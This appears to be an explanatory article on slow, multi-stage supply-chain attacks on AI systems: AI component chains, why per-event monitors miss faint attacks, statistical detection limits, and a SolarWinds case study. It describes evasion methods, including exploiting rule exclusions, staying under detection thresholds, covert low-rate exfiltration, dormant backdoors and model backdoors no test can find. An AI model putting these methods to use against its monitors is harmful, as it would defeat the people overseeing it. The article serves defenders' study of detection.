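# Slow-burn supply-chain attacks on AI systems, and why single alerts do not reveal them

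## The AI supply chain and the stages of a slow attack

A supply-chain attack reaches its target through a component, tool or supplier the target trusts. An attacker who wants to get into a bank, for example, tampers with a program that the bank will install, and the same program then works against every other organisation that installs it. Attackers have used this method on ordinary software for years. The best-known case is SolarWinds, whose network-management updates carried malicious code to its customers in 2020. Organisations that build AI systems also face these attacks, including some new forms, because they install trained models and datasets as well as programs.

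Attackers rarely first enter an organisation through a supply-chain compromise. The security firm Mandiant traced 0.2% of initial intrusions in its 2025 analysis directly to one. *An Empirical Study of Observability Limits in Advanced Software Supply Chain Attacks* (Tan, Brierley and colleagues, 2026) cites this figure and adds that the damage further down the chain is often far out of proportion to the initial compromise.

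A slow-burn attack is a supply-chain attack whose stages are spread over a long time, through patient preparation, dormancy or a series of linked compromises. Many other supply-chain attacks are over within an hour. Each stage of a slow-burn attack can look like ordinary work, so a monitor that judges one action at a time may raise no alarm, or one that reveals very little about the other stages.

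### What an AI system is assembled from

A company that offers an AI application writes some of it and gets the rest from others. Guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) and agencies of seven other countries divides the components into training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and outside services.

The software comes mostly as packages, which are ready-made pieces of code. Programs install them from a registry, a public store such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. A package's maintainers decide what goes into it. The registry's operator decides who may upload, and can withdraw a bad release. An automated system called the build pipeline (often CI/CD) tests and builds the software, then publishes it to the registry using credentials it holds. Anyone who can alter the pipeline's instructions can publish in the maintainers' name.

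Model weights, the numbers a model acquires in training, have their own registries. The best known, Hugging Face, holds more than two million models, according to *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026). Few of these models are built from scratch. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) traced the lineage of 109,211 models and found that 42.8% of the base models in its dataset were themselves products of fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. It also found 26 root models, each at the top of a family tree more than 1,000 models wide. Controlling one of those 26 is far more valuable to an attacker than controlling an average model.

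Training data has a longer and less clear history, because developers now use models to write, filter and grade the data for other models. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) describes a system that reads the public documents behind a model release, lists every model and dataset that fed into it, and then repeats the search for each of those. For four unusually well-documented releases, the system found 1,060 dependencies in chains up to eight links long, including some the developers had not known about. That is a lower limit, since the system finds only documented dependencies. Agencies of the G7 countries and the European Union have published a minimum content for AI component lists, which according to SecurityWeek covers models, datasets and infrastructure, but developers can list only the components they know about.

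Agents, programs in which a model chooses and carries out actions, add components that may arrive after the system is in service. These include MCP servers, which connect a model to outside tools and data through a common protocol, and skills, which extend what an agent can do. *AgentFlow* (2026) describes how third parties publish such components and how agents can discover, install and invoke them while running. A review at build time does not cover tools that an agent adds later. *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (2026) records an industry meeting where participants worried that connectors able to fetch code from internal repositories, or even from documents, widen the supply chain in ways that are hard to see.

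All of this depends on chip makers, cloud companies and firms that label data, and no single party sees the whole chain. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) lists about 9,700 organisations extracted from over 13,000 public documents, but even this map omits private deals.

At several points in the AI supply chain, one party's code runs with another party's privileges before anyone has looked at it. An npm package can include a script that runs at installation. In October 2026, a malicious release of the developer kit for Tensorlake, a platform for running AI agents, used such a script, so even developers who never started the product ran the malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026). Python processes certain files every time it starts. In November 2026, two releases of agent-framework, Microsoft's official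 toolkit for building AI agents, carried credential-stealing code in such a file, as Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026) reports. Many developers save models in Python's pickle format, and *Malicious AI Models Undermine Software Supply-Chain Security* explains how an attacker can embed commands in a pickle file that run as soon as someone loads it.

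Cloud providers also trust many build pipelines enough to issue them a new access token on request, and the credential-stealing code in agent-framework tried to request one. Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder told Help Net Security that such a pipeline is in effect a credential itself, so replacing the stored passwords does not shut the attacker out.

The usual checks can pass even when an artefact contains malicious code. A checksum, a short fingerprint computed from a file, confirms that the file matches the published version, but the Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that it does not cover changes made before publication. An origin record (also called an attestation) is a signed statement of who built an artefact, from what source and by what process. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) summarises SLSA, a framework that grades such assurances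 in four levels. But if a trusted maintainer puts a malicious line into the source code, the build system will still issue an accurate origin record for the resulting artefact.

### One alert out of five steps

Defenders work from telemetry, the records a system keeps of its own processes, files, logins and network connections. A detection event is one alert or finding that a monitor produces about one action, file or log record. One such event may contain little information. For example, a hypothetical insurer runs an AI assistant that reads claim letters, and retrains it every month on letters in its cloud storage.

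1. In March a volunteer begins to fix bugs in a small open-source package that extracts text from scanned letters. By August the tired maintainer has given the volunteer the right to publish releases.
2. In September the volunteer publishes a release that repairs a real fault and adds a short installation script. The insurer's build pipeline fetches it overnight, along with forty other updates.
3. The script reads the pipeline's settings, as many installation scripts do, and sends a small "usage report" to a web address. The report contains a storage credential.
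4. Three weeks later someone logs in to the insurer's storage with that credential, from an unfamiliar address, and lists the folders.
5. The next day someone replaces one file of training letters with a slightly longer one. After the next retraining the assistant approves any claim that contains a certain phrase.

Suppose the monitor raises an alert at step four. Nobody the analyst asks recognises the login, so she revokes the credential, issues a new one and closes the ticket. This is a sensible response to what the alert contains. However, the package is still in the pipeline, and the next night's build exposes the new credential to the attacker, who proceeds to step five. The analyst does not know that other companies installed the same release, because the evidence of those thefts is in those companies' logs. She also cannot tell what the attacker wants, since someone who lists folders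 may intend to steal data, encrypt it for ransom or alter it.

She doesn't know the attack vector, the whole route from the attacker's first foothold to the final harm, which here runs from a volunteer's account to an altered training file. She also doesn't know the campaign, meaning all the actions one attacker takes towards one aim, across victims, packages and time. If somebody traces the login back to the package, the package's version number becomes an indicator of compromise, a trace that other companies can search for in their own records.

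Tracing the attack back requires a join key, an identifier shared by two records, such as a process, user or connection number, that lets an analyst link them. The build log in the example records a package and a process, while the storage log records a credential and an address. Unless both also record the same credential number, the analyst can link them only by their timestamps, which are three weeks apart. With enough join keys, an analyst can draw a provenance graph, which shows how processes, files, users and connections acted on one another. A stateful monitor, one that keeps evidence from earlier events and uses it to judge later ones, could still have the odd "usage report" in memory when the strange login occurs.

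Setting the monitor to flag all five steps instead would raise the false-positive rate, the share of harmless events that a detector flags, and give the analyst too many alerts to review. In their experiments, Tan and colleagues sort attack records under five labels and name a harmless event that resembles each one: installation can look like a routine update, authentication like a token refresh, download like the fetching of a dependency, outbound connection like normal web traffic, and exfiltration (the removal of data) like a backup.

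Responding to only part of an attack can also do harm. According to Mishcon de Reya, the Tensorlake malware monitored the GitHub tokens it had stolen, and if the owner revoked one, it could, under certain conditions, run code designed to wipe the victim's home directory.

### The seven stages and who can observe them

MITRE ATT&CK is a public catalogue of attackers' actions, maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. It sorts these actions into tactics (the goal, such as initial access) and techniques (the method), and security researchers use it as a common vocabulary. Its entry *Supply Chain Compromise* (2018) lists points where attackers can tamper with a product, from development tools and source code to update channels and goods in transit.

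*FuseChain* (Tan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) groups the tactics used in software supply-chain attacks into seven stages. An attack may skip or repeat stages.

| Stage | What the attacker does | Who is best placed to observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Opens accounts, earns or steals publishing rights, tests them | Maintainer, code host, registry |
| Delivery | Gets the tampered package, update or model to the target | Registry; build service, if the attacker hijacked the pipeline; victim, in download logs |
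| Execution | Runs code at installation, start-up or model loading | Victim; build service, if the code runs there |
| Persistence | Arranges to survive a restart or a change of password | Victim, cloud provider |
| Discovery | Searches for credentials and valuable data | Victim, in file and process records |
| Command and control | Sends instructions to the planted code | Network operator, victim |
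| Exfiltration | Sends the stolen data out, or does the intended damage | Network operator, victim |

No party in the right-hand column has records for all seven rows. The victim usually has no records of the preparation, and the maintainer who could have noticed an odd new contributor never sees the stolen data leave. The victim's own evidence is also scattered. *FuseChain* gives the example of a payload that appears in web logs, but only process records show how it runs, and only network metadata reveals the connections over which it receives commands.

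A campaign on GitHub, the largest host of source code, shows how routine the first stage can look. According to *Атака вышла за пределы GitHub* (2026), a Russian-language account of findings by the company Aikido Security, attackers with stolen accounts first opened 61,879 pull requests (proposals to change a project) under the title "docs: dependency audit notes". Each added a small file of notes. The attackers wanted to learn which accounts could write to which projects, and about 91% of the requests were still open when Aikido analysed them. They then made malicious changes to 8,093 repositories between 10 and 12 November 2026. In one documented case the harmful file appeared at 14:01 and was gone by 14:05, so a maintainer who inspected the project the next day would have found it clean. The attackers' script also tried to create new access keys at Amazon's cloud service and to add credentials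 to applications in Microsoft's. These steps belong to the persistence stage, and they leave traces in the cloud account rather than in the code repository.

### Three sources of slowness

Building trust takes time because other people have to grant it. An attacker who wants publishing rights may first do months of honest work. The contributor behind the backdoor in the compression library XZ Utils did this. The work is public, but each contribution is useful, so a reviewer who judges it on its merits will rightly accept it.

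The dormant stage begins after delivery. A backdoor is hidden behaviour, in code or in a model, that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The Australian Cyber Security Centre notes that a model with a backdoor performs normally the rest of the time, so it will pass ordinary tests unless a tester happens to use the trigger. Some attackers also distribute malicious software widely but, according to MITRE, follow up only with specific victims. For all other recipients, the attack stops early, and their logs contain no trace of later stages.

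Linked compromises are slow in a different way. Each may take minutes, but the first supplies credentials or access for the second, which can come later because a stolen credential works until it expires or somebody revokes it. MITRE calls the result a "second-order" compromise. Its software entry, *Supply Chain Compromise* (2020), gives the example of 3CX, a maker of telephone software that attackers entered through a discontinued trading program they had already tampered with. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports a malicious release in October 2026 of LiteLLM, a package that connects programs to AI models. According to the company, an attacker had taken engineers' tokens from the logs of an exposed server. The evidence of linked compromises is plentiful but belongs to several organisations, each of which may regard its own part as a closed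 incident.

Keeping the victim's logs for longer may help with dormant code that eventually runs, but it cannot reveal a contributor's history in someone else's project or a theft at a supplier. The victim may also get very little warning at the end of the attack. Of the 16,223 malicious packages with a labelled trigger that Tan and colleagues examined, 15,583 (96%) activated at installation. The code can search for credentials and send them out in the same session.

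The agent-framework attack moved at that speed. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*, PyPI quarantined the first malicious release after 31 minutes, the attacker uploaded another two minutes later, and PyPI removed that one after about eight minutes. The malware sent out the stolen data in a single request. PyPI caught both releases quickly, but the second upload shows that removing the first had not removed the attacker's access. None of the analyses that Help Net Security reviewed explains how the attacker obtained the publishing rights, so we don't know whether a longer campaign preceded those 41 minutes.

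## Why judging events one at a time fails: the statistics

Hostile events are rare in almost any telemetry, which limits a monitor that judges each event by itself. Suppose a company records 1,000,000 events a day, of which 10 belong to an attack. Its detector flags 90% of hostile events and has a false-positive rate of 0.1%. On an average day, it flags 9 of the 10 hostile events and about 1,000 harmless ones. An analyst who opens one of these alerts at random has less than a 1% chance of seeing part of the attack.

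### Why accurate detectors produce mostly false alarms

People commit the base-rate fallacy when they judge an alarm by the accuracy of the detector and forget how rare the thing is that it looks for. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked out what this means for computer security. By Bayes' theorem, the share of alerts that are genuine equals

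h·d / (h·d + (1 − h)·f)

where h is the share of events that are hostile, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate. Since h is tiny and 1 − h is nearly 1, f dominates the result.

Axelsson assumed a small installation with 1,000,000 log records a day and two intrusions, each of which leaves about ten records. Even if the detector catches every intrusion, its false-positive rate must be about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of the alerts to be genuine. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are genuine, and Axelsson expected that everyone would stop reacting to the alarm. The detection rate matters much less. With a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, lowering the detection rate from 100% to 70% reduces the share of genuine alerts from about 67% to 58%.

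Axelsson admitted that his inputs were subjective, but a later measurement is consistent with his argument. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) cites a security centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01%, or about 2 to 13 a day, corresponded to true attacks.

Analysts respond by making their detectors less sensitive. They raise a threshold, or they add an exclusion so that a rule ignores, for example, a backup program that reads the whole disk. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran followed nine years of changes to a large public collection of detection rules in a format called Sigma. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, and an estimated 86.7% of exclusions are still in force after three years. Each exclusion makes sense when maintainers add it, but 64.1% of those that refer to a file path apply to any program with the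 right file name, so an attacker can qualify just by choosing that name. The rules in the study also judge each log record separately, so a faint event that gets past a rule does not affect how the rule treats later ones.

### Forty faint events

A monitor can do much better by adding weak evidence together. Suppose it gives each event a suspicion score. Harmless events have normally distributed scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and hostile events have the same distribution but with mean 1. The two groups overlap heavily, so an analyst can learn very little from a score of 1 or 2. If each test is allowed a false alarm rate of one in a million, the threshold is 4.75.

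Suppose an attack produces 40 events. Each has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of scoring above 4.75, and the chance that any of the 40 does so is about 0.35%. If the monitor sums the 40 scores instead, the attack's total averages 40. The total for 40 harmless events averages 0 with a standard deviation of √40, or about 6.3, so a threshold 4.75 standard deviations above that average is about 30. The attack exceeds it roughly 94% of the time. This comparison favours the single-event monitor, because it has 40 chances to raise a false alarm instead of one.

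Summing works because the signal grows with the number of hostile events, while the random variation grows only with the square root of the number of events in the pool. It fails when the pool contains too many harmless events. If nobody knows which 40 events are hostile and the monitor sums all 4,000 events of the day, the attack still adds 40 to the total, but the standard deviation is now about 63. The chance of detection falls to about 0.002%, far lower than when events are judged one at a time. Even mixing just 60 harmless events with the 40 hostile ones reduces the chance from 94% to 23%.

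Pooling therefore helps only if the monitor links the right events. Security teams usually link them by machine or user. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a PDF reader that crashes, a new user account and heavy outbound traffic. None of these is worth investigating alone, but together on one system within a day they may point to malware that is stealing data. Across eight datasets, the best combinations of such rules ranked true alerts above false ones 92% of the time on average, compared with 72% for ranking by severity.

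Most of the published rules that Uetz and colleagues collected look back over 24 hours, seven days or 30 days, and a slow attacker can wait longer than that between steps. A longer window alone would not have helped the insurer in the earlier example, because a monitor that groups events by machine would have put the theft from the build pipeline and the login to cloud storage in different groups.

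### The cost of searching for the right group

Without information about which events belong together, a monitor can test many groupings. Each extra grouping gives harmless events another chance to look suspicious, so the alert threshold must rise to keep false alarms from increasing. The table continues the example of 40 hostile events among 4,000. In every row, the monitor is allowed a false alarm rate of one per million days, divided equally among its tests.

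| What the monitor sums | Number of tests | Chance of detecting the attack |
|---|---|---|
| The 40 hostile events, already linked | 1 | 94% |
| 100 groups of 40 events with a common join key, one of them the attacker's | 100 | 76% |
| Every run of 40 consecutive events, one of them the attacker's | 3,961 | 54% |
| Every possible set of 40 events | about 10⁹⁶ | practically none |
| All 4,000 events together | 1 | 0.002% |

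A join key such as a credential number is very useful here, because the monitor can check all 100 credentials without knowing which one the attacker holds and lose only 18 percentage points. Statisticians call the search through runs of consecutive events a scan, and *Calibrating the scan statistic with size-dependent critical values* (2021) describes it as the standard tool for a signal at an unknown position. A scan is fast to compute, but a patient attacker's 40 actions are not consecutive.

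The search through all possible sets fails for a simple reason. Among 4,000 harmless events, the 40 highest scores average about 2.7 by luck alone, so the most suspicious set will consist mainly of harmless events. *On Statistical-Computational Gaps in Graph Combinatorial Testing Problems* (2026) contains a general threshold for such searches. With scores of standard deviation 1, the average score in a group of K events has to reach about

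√(2·ln(2N/α) / K)

where N is the number of candidate groupings and α the permitted error. For 100 groups of 40 events the result is just under 1, which is how strong the hostile events in the example are. For every possible set it is about 3.4. The number of groupings enters only through its logarithm, so a monitor can afford thousands of them, but it cannot afford 10⁹⁶.

Detection therefore depends on how far a defender can narrow down the candidates before the search. *On combinatorial testing problems* (2009) proves that the structure of the candidate sets is crucial to whether detection is possible at all. The version closest to a supply-chain attack is in *Searching for a trail of evidence in a maze*, where the slightly raised scores lie along an unknown path through a graph. A provenance graph gives the analyst a problem of this kind, because it admits only chains in which each event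 acted on the next. If every event has two possible successors, about a trillion paths of 40 steps lead from a given starting point, and the formula above requires an average score of about 1.45. This is still more than the example's attack produces, but much less than 3.4. The calculation also assumes that the logs record every link in the chain.

### Adding up evidence as it arrives

So far the monitor has waited for all 40 events before deciding. In practice it has to choose after each event whether to raise an alarm or keep watching. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* explains that because so few users are hackers, a firm that acts on every signal wastes a lot of money, while one that ignores the signals gets no benefit from its detector. The paper proposes waiting-time policies as an alternative.

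Abraham Wald developed the basic theory of such decisions in the 1940s. His sequential test converts each score x into a measure of evidence, the logarithm of p₁(x)/p₀(x), where p₁ is the probability of that score if the event is hostile and p₀ its probability if the event is harmless. The monitor adds up these values. In the running example each value is x − 0.5, so a score of 2 adds 1.5 to the total and a score of 0 subtracts 0.5. The monitor raises an alarm when the total reaches an upper limit, dismisses the suspicion when it reaches a lower limit, and otherwise waits for the next event.

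For a permitted false-alarm probability α, the upper limit is roughly ln(1/α). If a hostile event adds D units of evidence on average, the test needs about

ln(1/α) / D

hostile events to reach it. Statisticians call D the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and for normal scores it is half the square of the difference between the two means. With α at one in a million, ln(1/α) is 13.8. The attack with a mean score of 1 has a D of 0.5, and the test detects it after about 28 events. An attack with a mean score of 0.1 has a D of 0.005 and takes about 2,760. A signal ten times fainter thus takes a hundred times as many events. A stricter error limit is cheap by comparison, since going from one in a million to one in a billion raises 28 events only to 41.

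Wald's test starts at a known moment, but a defender does not know when an attack will begin. The cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in the 1950s, solves this with a small change to the running total S:

Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + ln[p₁(xₙ)/p₀(xₙ)])

The monitor raises an alarm when S reaches a fixed threshold. As *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) explains, the evidence drifts downwards before the change and upwards after it. Because S cannot fall below zero, a long quiet period does not offset the evidence of a later attack. *Asymptotically Optimal Change Detection for Unnormalized Pre- and Post-Change Distributions* (2024) cites George Moustakides's 1986 proof that CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case detection delay for a given rate of false alarms.

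That delay is again about ln(γ)/D, where γ is the average number of events between false alarms. This formula overestimates the delay for faint attacks. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026) derive a more exact one in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*. For the attack with a mean score of 0.1, it gives a delay of about 1,500 events instead of 2,760.

CUSUM is about the simplest stateful monitor, since it stores only one number. But it is designed for a stream in which every event comes from the attack once the attack starts. If only one event in 100 is hostile, the total returns to zero long before the next hostile event, because each harmless event subtracts 0.5 on average. The operator could tune the monitor to the diluted signal, an average shift of 0.01, but by Ramtin and colleagues' formula it would then need about 60,000 events, about 600 of them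 hostile, to detect the attack. If a join key separated the attacker's events into their own stream, the monitor would need fewer than 30.

### Attacks that a defender can detect but not locate

Sometimes a defender can prove that hostile events are present without being able to point to any of them. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, studied this situation with a method that goes back to the statistician John Tukey. Tukey told his students about a young psychologist who ran 250 tests and was proud that 11 were significant at the 5% level, although chance alone would produce 12.5. Higher criticism makes the same comparison at many levels at once:

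HC = max over t of √n·(F(t) − t) / √(t(1 − t))

Here n is the number of events, t is a significance level, and F(t) is the share of events that are significant at that level. If all events are harmless, F(t) should be close to t for every t.

In one of their simulations, Donoho and Jin drew 1,000,000 harmless scores and then replaced 1,000 of them with scores averaging 2.04, which here represent hostile events. Adding up all the scores helps little, because the 1,000 faint signals raise the total by only about two standard deviations. Donoho and Jin show that for signals this weak, it is best to count the scores above twice the hostile mean, here about 4.07. About 23 harmless events exceed that level by chance, and about 21 hostile ones do too. The total of 44 is more than four standard deviations above the 23 expected by chance, which is good evidence that something is wrong. But around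 half of those 44 events are harmless, and nearly all of the 1,000 hostile events score lower, among far more harmless ones. A company with this result has reason to investigate, but it does not know which credential to revoke.

Even this kind of proof is impossible when the hostile events are too weak. Donoho and Jin write the hostile share of n events as n^(−β) and the mean hostile score as √(2r·ln n), so a larger β means rarer hostile events and a larger r means stronger ones. As n grows, reliable detection requires r to exceed β − ½ when β lies between ½ and ¾, and (1 − √(1 − β))² when β lies between ¾ and 1. Every method fails below this boundary, even if it is given the exact expected number of hostile events and their strength. Higher criticism succeeds above the boundary and does not need that information.

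These results describe very large samples, and real logs may be too small for them to apply. Donoho and Jin calculated one case safely above the boundary, with β = ½ and r = 0.05, where detection should work in theory. Even with ten billion events, the expected signal was smaller than the value that higher criticism typically reaches by chance.

### The square-root law

A sender who can choose how faint to make the signal can do better still. In *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012) consider someone who sends a message over a noisy channel while a warden listens. The warden knows how the noise behaves, sees the whole transmission and applies the best possible test to all of it at once. Bash and colleagues prove that in n uses of the channel the sender can still get a number of bits proportional to √n to the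 receiver, while the warden does hardly better than guessing whether a message was sent. If the number of bits grows faster than √n, either the warden detects the transmission or the receiver cannot read it reliably.

Each time the sender uses the channel with a signal of power P, the warden gains evidence proportional to P², so n uses give evidence proportional to n·P². The sender can hold this total constant by reducing P in proportion to 1/√n. The amount of data that gets through is proportional to n·P, so it then grows as √n. A patient sender can therefore hide more data, but hiding ten times as much takes a hundred times as much background traffic.

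Whether an attacker can steal something this way depends on its size. If we ignore the constant in the law, which depends on the noise, an access token of 40 characters (320 bits) needs about 100,000 uses of the channel. A model whose weights fill 100 gigabytes would need more than 10²³ uses, which would take longer than a human lifetime. The law therefore protects large files much better than credentials, which most of the malicious packages described earlier were designed to steal.

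Ramtin and colleagues find a similar limit for an attacker who faces CUSUM and knows how often it raises false alarms. If false alarms occur once in a million events and the attacker shifts the average score by 0.001, their formula gives a detection delay of about 560,000 events. An operator can then hardly tell a true alarm from a false one, since both take about equally long to appear. But such a small shift also makes the attacker's progress very slow. If the harm per event is proportional to the shift, the greatest total harm before detection grows only with the square root of the interval between false alarms.

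The conditions of the law also suggest what defenders can do. The sender and receiver normally share a secret that the warden lacks, and the sender needs noise to hide in. *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection* (Wang, Wornell and Zheng, 2015) extends the result from radio-like noise to channels with a finite set of symbols, provided that silence does not look like a mixture of the sender's other symbols. Some channels can carry more hidden information. For example, *Low Probability of Detection Communication* (2019) cites work on the timing of packets in a queue, where the hidden message can grow in proportion to the traffic. A build pipeline that is allowed to contact only a handful of known addresses offers much less cover than one with open internet access. An attacker also cannot spread every action thinly, because a malicious release cannot be partly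 in the registry.

### Where the assumptions break

The calculations above treat events as independent, but real events rarely are. For example, one nightly job may produce hundreds of similar records. If every pair of the 40 scores has a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation of their sum rises from 6.3 to 14. A monitor that keeps its old threshold of 30 will then raise a false alarm in 1.6% of tests instead of one in a million. If the operator raises the threshold to restore the original error rate, the chance of detecting the attack falls from 94% to about 3%. Uetz and colleagues note that a harmless misconfiguration can set off many alerts, but usually from only one or a few rules. One of their methods therefore counts how many different rules have fired, which is a sensible way to limit the effect of correlation.

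The monitor also needs an accurate model of harmless behaviour, which changes over time. If a software update raises every harmless score by 0.1, the sum of a day's 4,000 events goes up by 400, or 6.3 standard deviations, and the monitor would raise a false alarm on about 94% of such days. Pooling magnifies a small error in the model of harmless behaviour as much as it magnifies a faint attack. The shape of the distribution also matters. *Detection of Sparse Mixtures* (2018) finds that when extreme harmless scores are common, tests that look for an excess of scores within some interval do better than tests based on a simple threshold.

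Except in the work of Ramtin and colleagues, the attacker in these statistical models does not react to the defender. A real attacker can read the public detection rules, choose a file name that an exclusion covers, or stop for a month. Cryptographers have also designed backdoors for AI models that, under standard assumptions, no efficient test can find. The percentages in the pooling example are therefore closer to a best case for the defender than to a forecast. Judging events one at a time still fails, because correlation and changing behaviour do not make a faint event easier to recognise by itself.

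### When one event is enough

Some events are distinctive enough that a monitor does not need to combine them with others. An action that is a million times more likely in an attack than in normal work supplies 13.8 units of evidence, as much as 28 average hostile events in the example. One such event is an exact match with the fingerprint of a known malicious package, which easily meets Axelsson's requirement because harmless files almost never produce one.

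Donoho and Jin's results also show that when hostile events are rare enough, the single highest score is as good a test as any that ignores how events are connected. This holds from β = ¾ upward, which for a million events means about 32 hostile ones or fewer. With 10 hostile events in a million, as in the calculation at the start, their average score has to exceed about 3.1 for such a test to detect them. A more elaborate statistic over the whole log would not help the defender in the limit of large samples, although linking the 10 events still would.

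A defender cannot count on seeing such an event. The fingerprint of a malicious package becomes an indicator of compromise only after somebody has discovered the attack, so it cannot help the first victims. Attackers also avoid distinctive actions when they can do so easily, for example by changing a file name. A login from an unfamiliar address is harder to avoid, but it is much weaker evidence because employees also log in from unfamiliar addresses when they travel.

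A strong event also makes the faint ones more useful. An analyst who has confirmed one hostile login can collect the events that share its credential or process and test that one group, instead of searching every possible grouping. If these are the 40 events in the example, her chance of recognising the attack in them returns to 94%.

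## Case reports of long preparation: SolarWinds and XZ Utils

The SolarWinds investigation began with a second phone registered to an employee's account, and the XZ Utils investigation with a login that took half a second too long. Both signs looked trivial, but by then the SolarWinds attackers had been at work for almost two years and the XZ Utils attacker for nearly two and a half. Neither attack targeted AI systems. The first exploited a build pipeline and the second a volunteer's publishing rights, and AI software also depends on build pipelines and on volunteers with publishing rights.

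### A change that existed only during compilation

SolarWinds sells Orion, a suite of programs that many large companies and US federal agencies use to manage their networks. The company's *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST*, published in January 2021, dates the earliest suspicious activity to September 2019. By May the company had found older traces and reported that the attackers had used stolen credentials to explore its development environment, internal systems and email for at least nine months before October 2019.

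The October 2019 Orion release contained modifications that the attackers apparently made only to test whether they could insert code into the build. They did not insert the real backdoor until the following year.

They wrote a program called SUNSPOT for this and installed it on the build server. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT*, an analysis by a security company that SolarWinds hired, explains how it worked. SUNSPOT checked every second whether MsBuild, the Microsoft tool that turns source code into finished software, was running. When MsBuild began to compile Orion, SUNSPOT replaced one source file with a version that contained a backdoor, which investigators named SUNBURST. SUNSPOT restored the original file after MsBuild finished. A developer who opened the file before or after the build would have seen the correct code, and the attackers never touched the source code repository.

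The attackers took care to avoid build errors, because developers would have looked for the cause. Before changing the source file, SUNSPOT compared its checksum with an expected value, so it left alone any version the attackers had not prepared for. The inserted code also switched off compiler warnings around itself to keep them out of the build log.

SolarWinds then signed the infected component like any other release. FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) dates the signature on one such file to 24 March 2020. The signature was genuine and correctly identified SolarWinds as the source, so a careful customer who checked it would have trusted the infected file more. SolarWinds has since begun to build its software in three separate environments and compare the results. A later section examines this type of remedy.

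### Two weeks of silence, then a choice of victims

SUNBURST stayed inactive until the infected file had been on the customer's disk for 12 to 14 days. A customer who ran the update on a test network for a week would have noticed nothing. The correlation rules described earlier that look back 24 hours or seven days would also have failed to link the installation to the first suspicious connection.

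After the wait, the backdoor checked where it was running. It did not run if it detected certain security software, according to the *Malware Analysis Report* from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. Eckels, Smith and Ballenthin (2020) add in *SUNBURST Additional Technical Details* that it stopped on machines outside a corporate Windows domain and on any whose domain name suggested a SolarWinds internal network. They believe these checks helped it evade antivirus software and investigators for seven months.

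The attackers chose their victims through DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses. SUNBURST looked up a subdomain of avsvmcloud.com that seemed random but encoded the name of the victim's network. The attackers ran the server that answered, so they could read the name and decide whether they were interested. Some answers permanently disabled the backdoor, while others activated it, and a further reply named the server it should take commands from. Until it got such an answer, it repeated the lookup at random intervals of up to nine hours. Once active, it disguised its traffic as the usage reports that Orion normally sends to SolarWinds.

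Up to 18,000 customers downloaded an infected version, but SolarWinds estimates from a sample of DNS data that the attackers hacked fewer than 100 of them. For the rest, the attack stopped early, in some cases because they never installed the update or ran it on a server without internet access. Their logs could contain little more than a signed update and perhaps some odd DNS lookups.

### From a second phone to the build server

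FireEye, a security company that then owned Mandiant, was one of the organisations the attackers chose. In late November 2020 it received an alert that a second phone had been registered to an employee's account for login codes. In his testimony to Congress, *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia*, FireEye's chief executive Mandia (2021) notes that such registrations are common when a popular new phone comes out. Dark Reading's *FireEye's Mandia* quotes him calling this one a "severity-zero alert". Staff turned this weak signal into a strong one by asking a single question of the employee, who had not registered a new phone.

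FireEye now knew that an intruder was using a stolen account, but not how the intruder had got in. According to Urgent Communications' *SolarWinds attackers lurked for ‘several months’ in FireEye’s network*, Mandia told senators that the attackers might be active for three hours one day and then stay away for a week. More than 100 employees worked on the investigation. On 8 December FireEye announced the intrusion, still not knowing the entry route. After following up almost every other lead, its investigators examined a SolarWinds server and decided to decompile the entire platform. They found the backdoor, told SolarWinds on 12 December and published indicators of compromise the next day. If FireEye had only removed the phone and reset the password, the backdoor would have remained.

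Other people may have seen signs of the attack earlier without recognising them. SolarWinds reviewed its support records and found two cases that it now believes may have been related. It had investigated the first with the customer and two outside security companies, but none of them had found the cause.

Reconstructing the attack required records from many places. CrowdStrike analysed the build server, and the accounting firm KPMG went through old firewall and access logs. SolarWinds combined records from its build platform with those from its Microsoft cloud accounts, after Microsoft had warned it of an intrusion there. The attackers had encoded each victim's network name in the DNS lookups, so investigators could decode the names and use them to link the attack to its victims. SolarWinds could not establish how the attackers first got in, but it listed an unknown flaw in another company's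 product, password guessing and social engineering as the most likely routes.

| Date | Action | Who could see it | What it looked like alone | What it meant afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 or earlier | Attackers use stolen credentials to explore internal systems | SolarWinds | Employees at work | Reconnaissance |
| October 2019 | They insert test code into an Orion release | SolarWinds; a customer who decompiled it | An unremarkable part of the product | A rehearsal |
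| February 2020 | They install SUNSPOT on the build server | SolarWinds | A Windows program that starts with the machine | The tool that inserted the backdoor |
| 24 March 2020 | SolarWinds signs an infected component | SolarWinds, customers | A valid signature | A backdoor with genuine proof of origin |
| Spring 2020 onwards | Customers install the update, and SUNBURST waits | Customers | Routine maintenance | The dormant stage |
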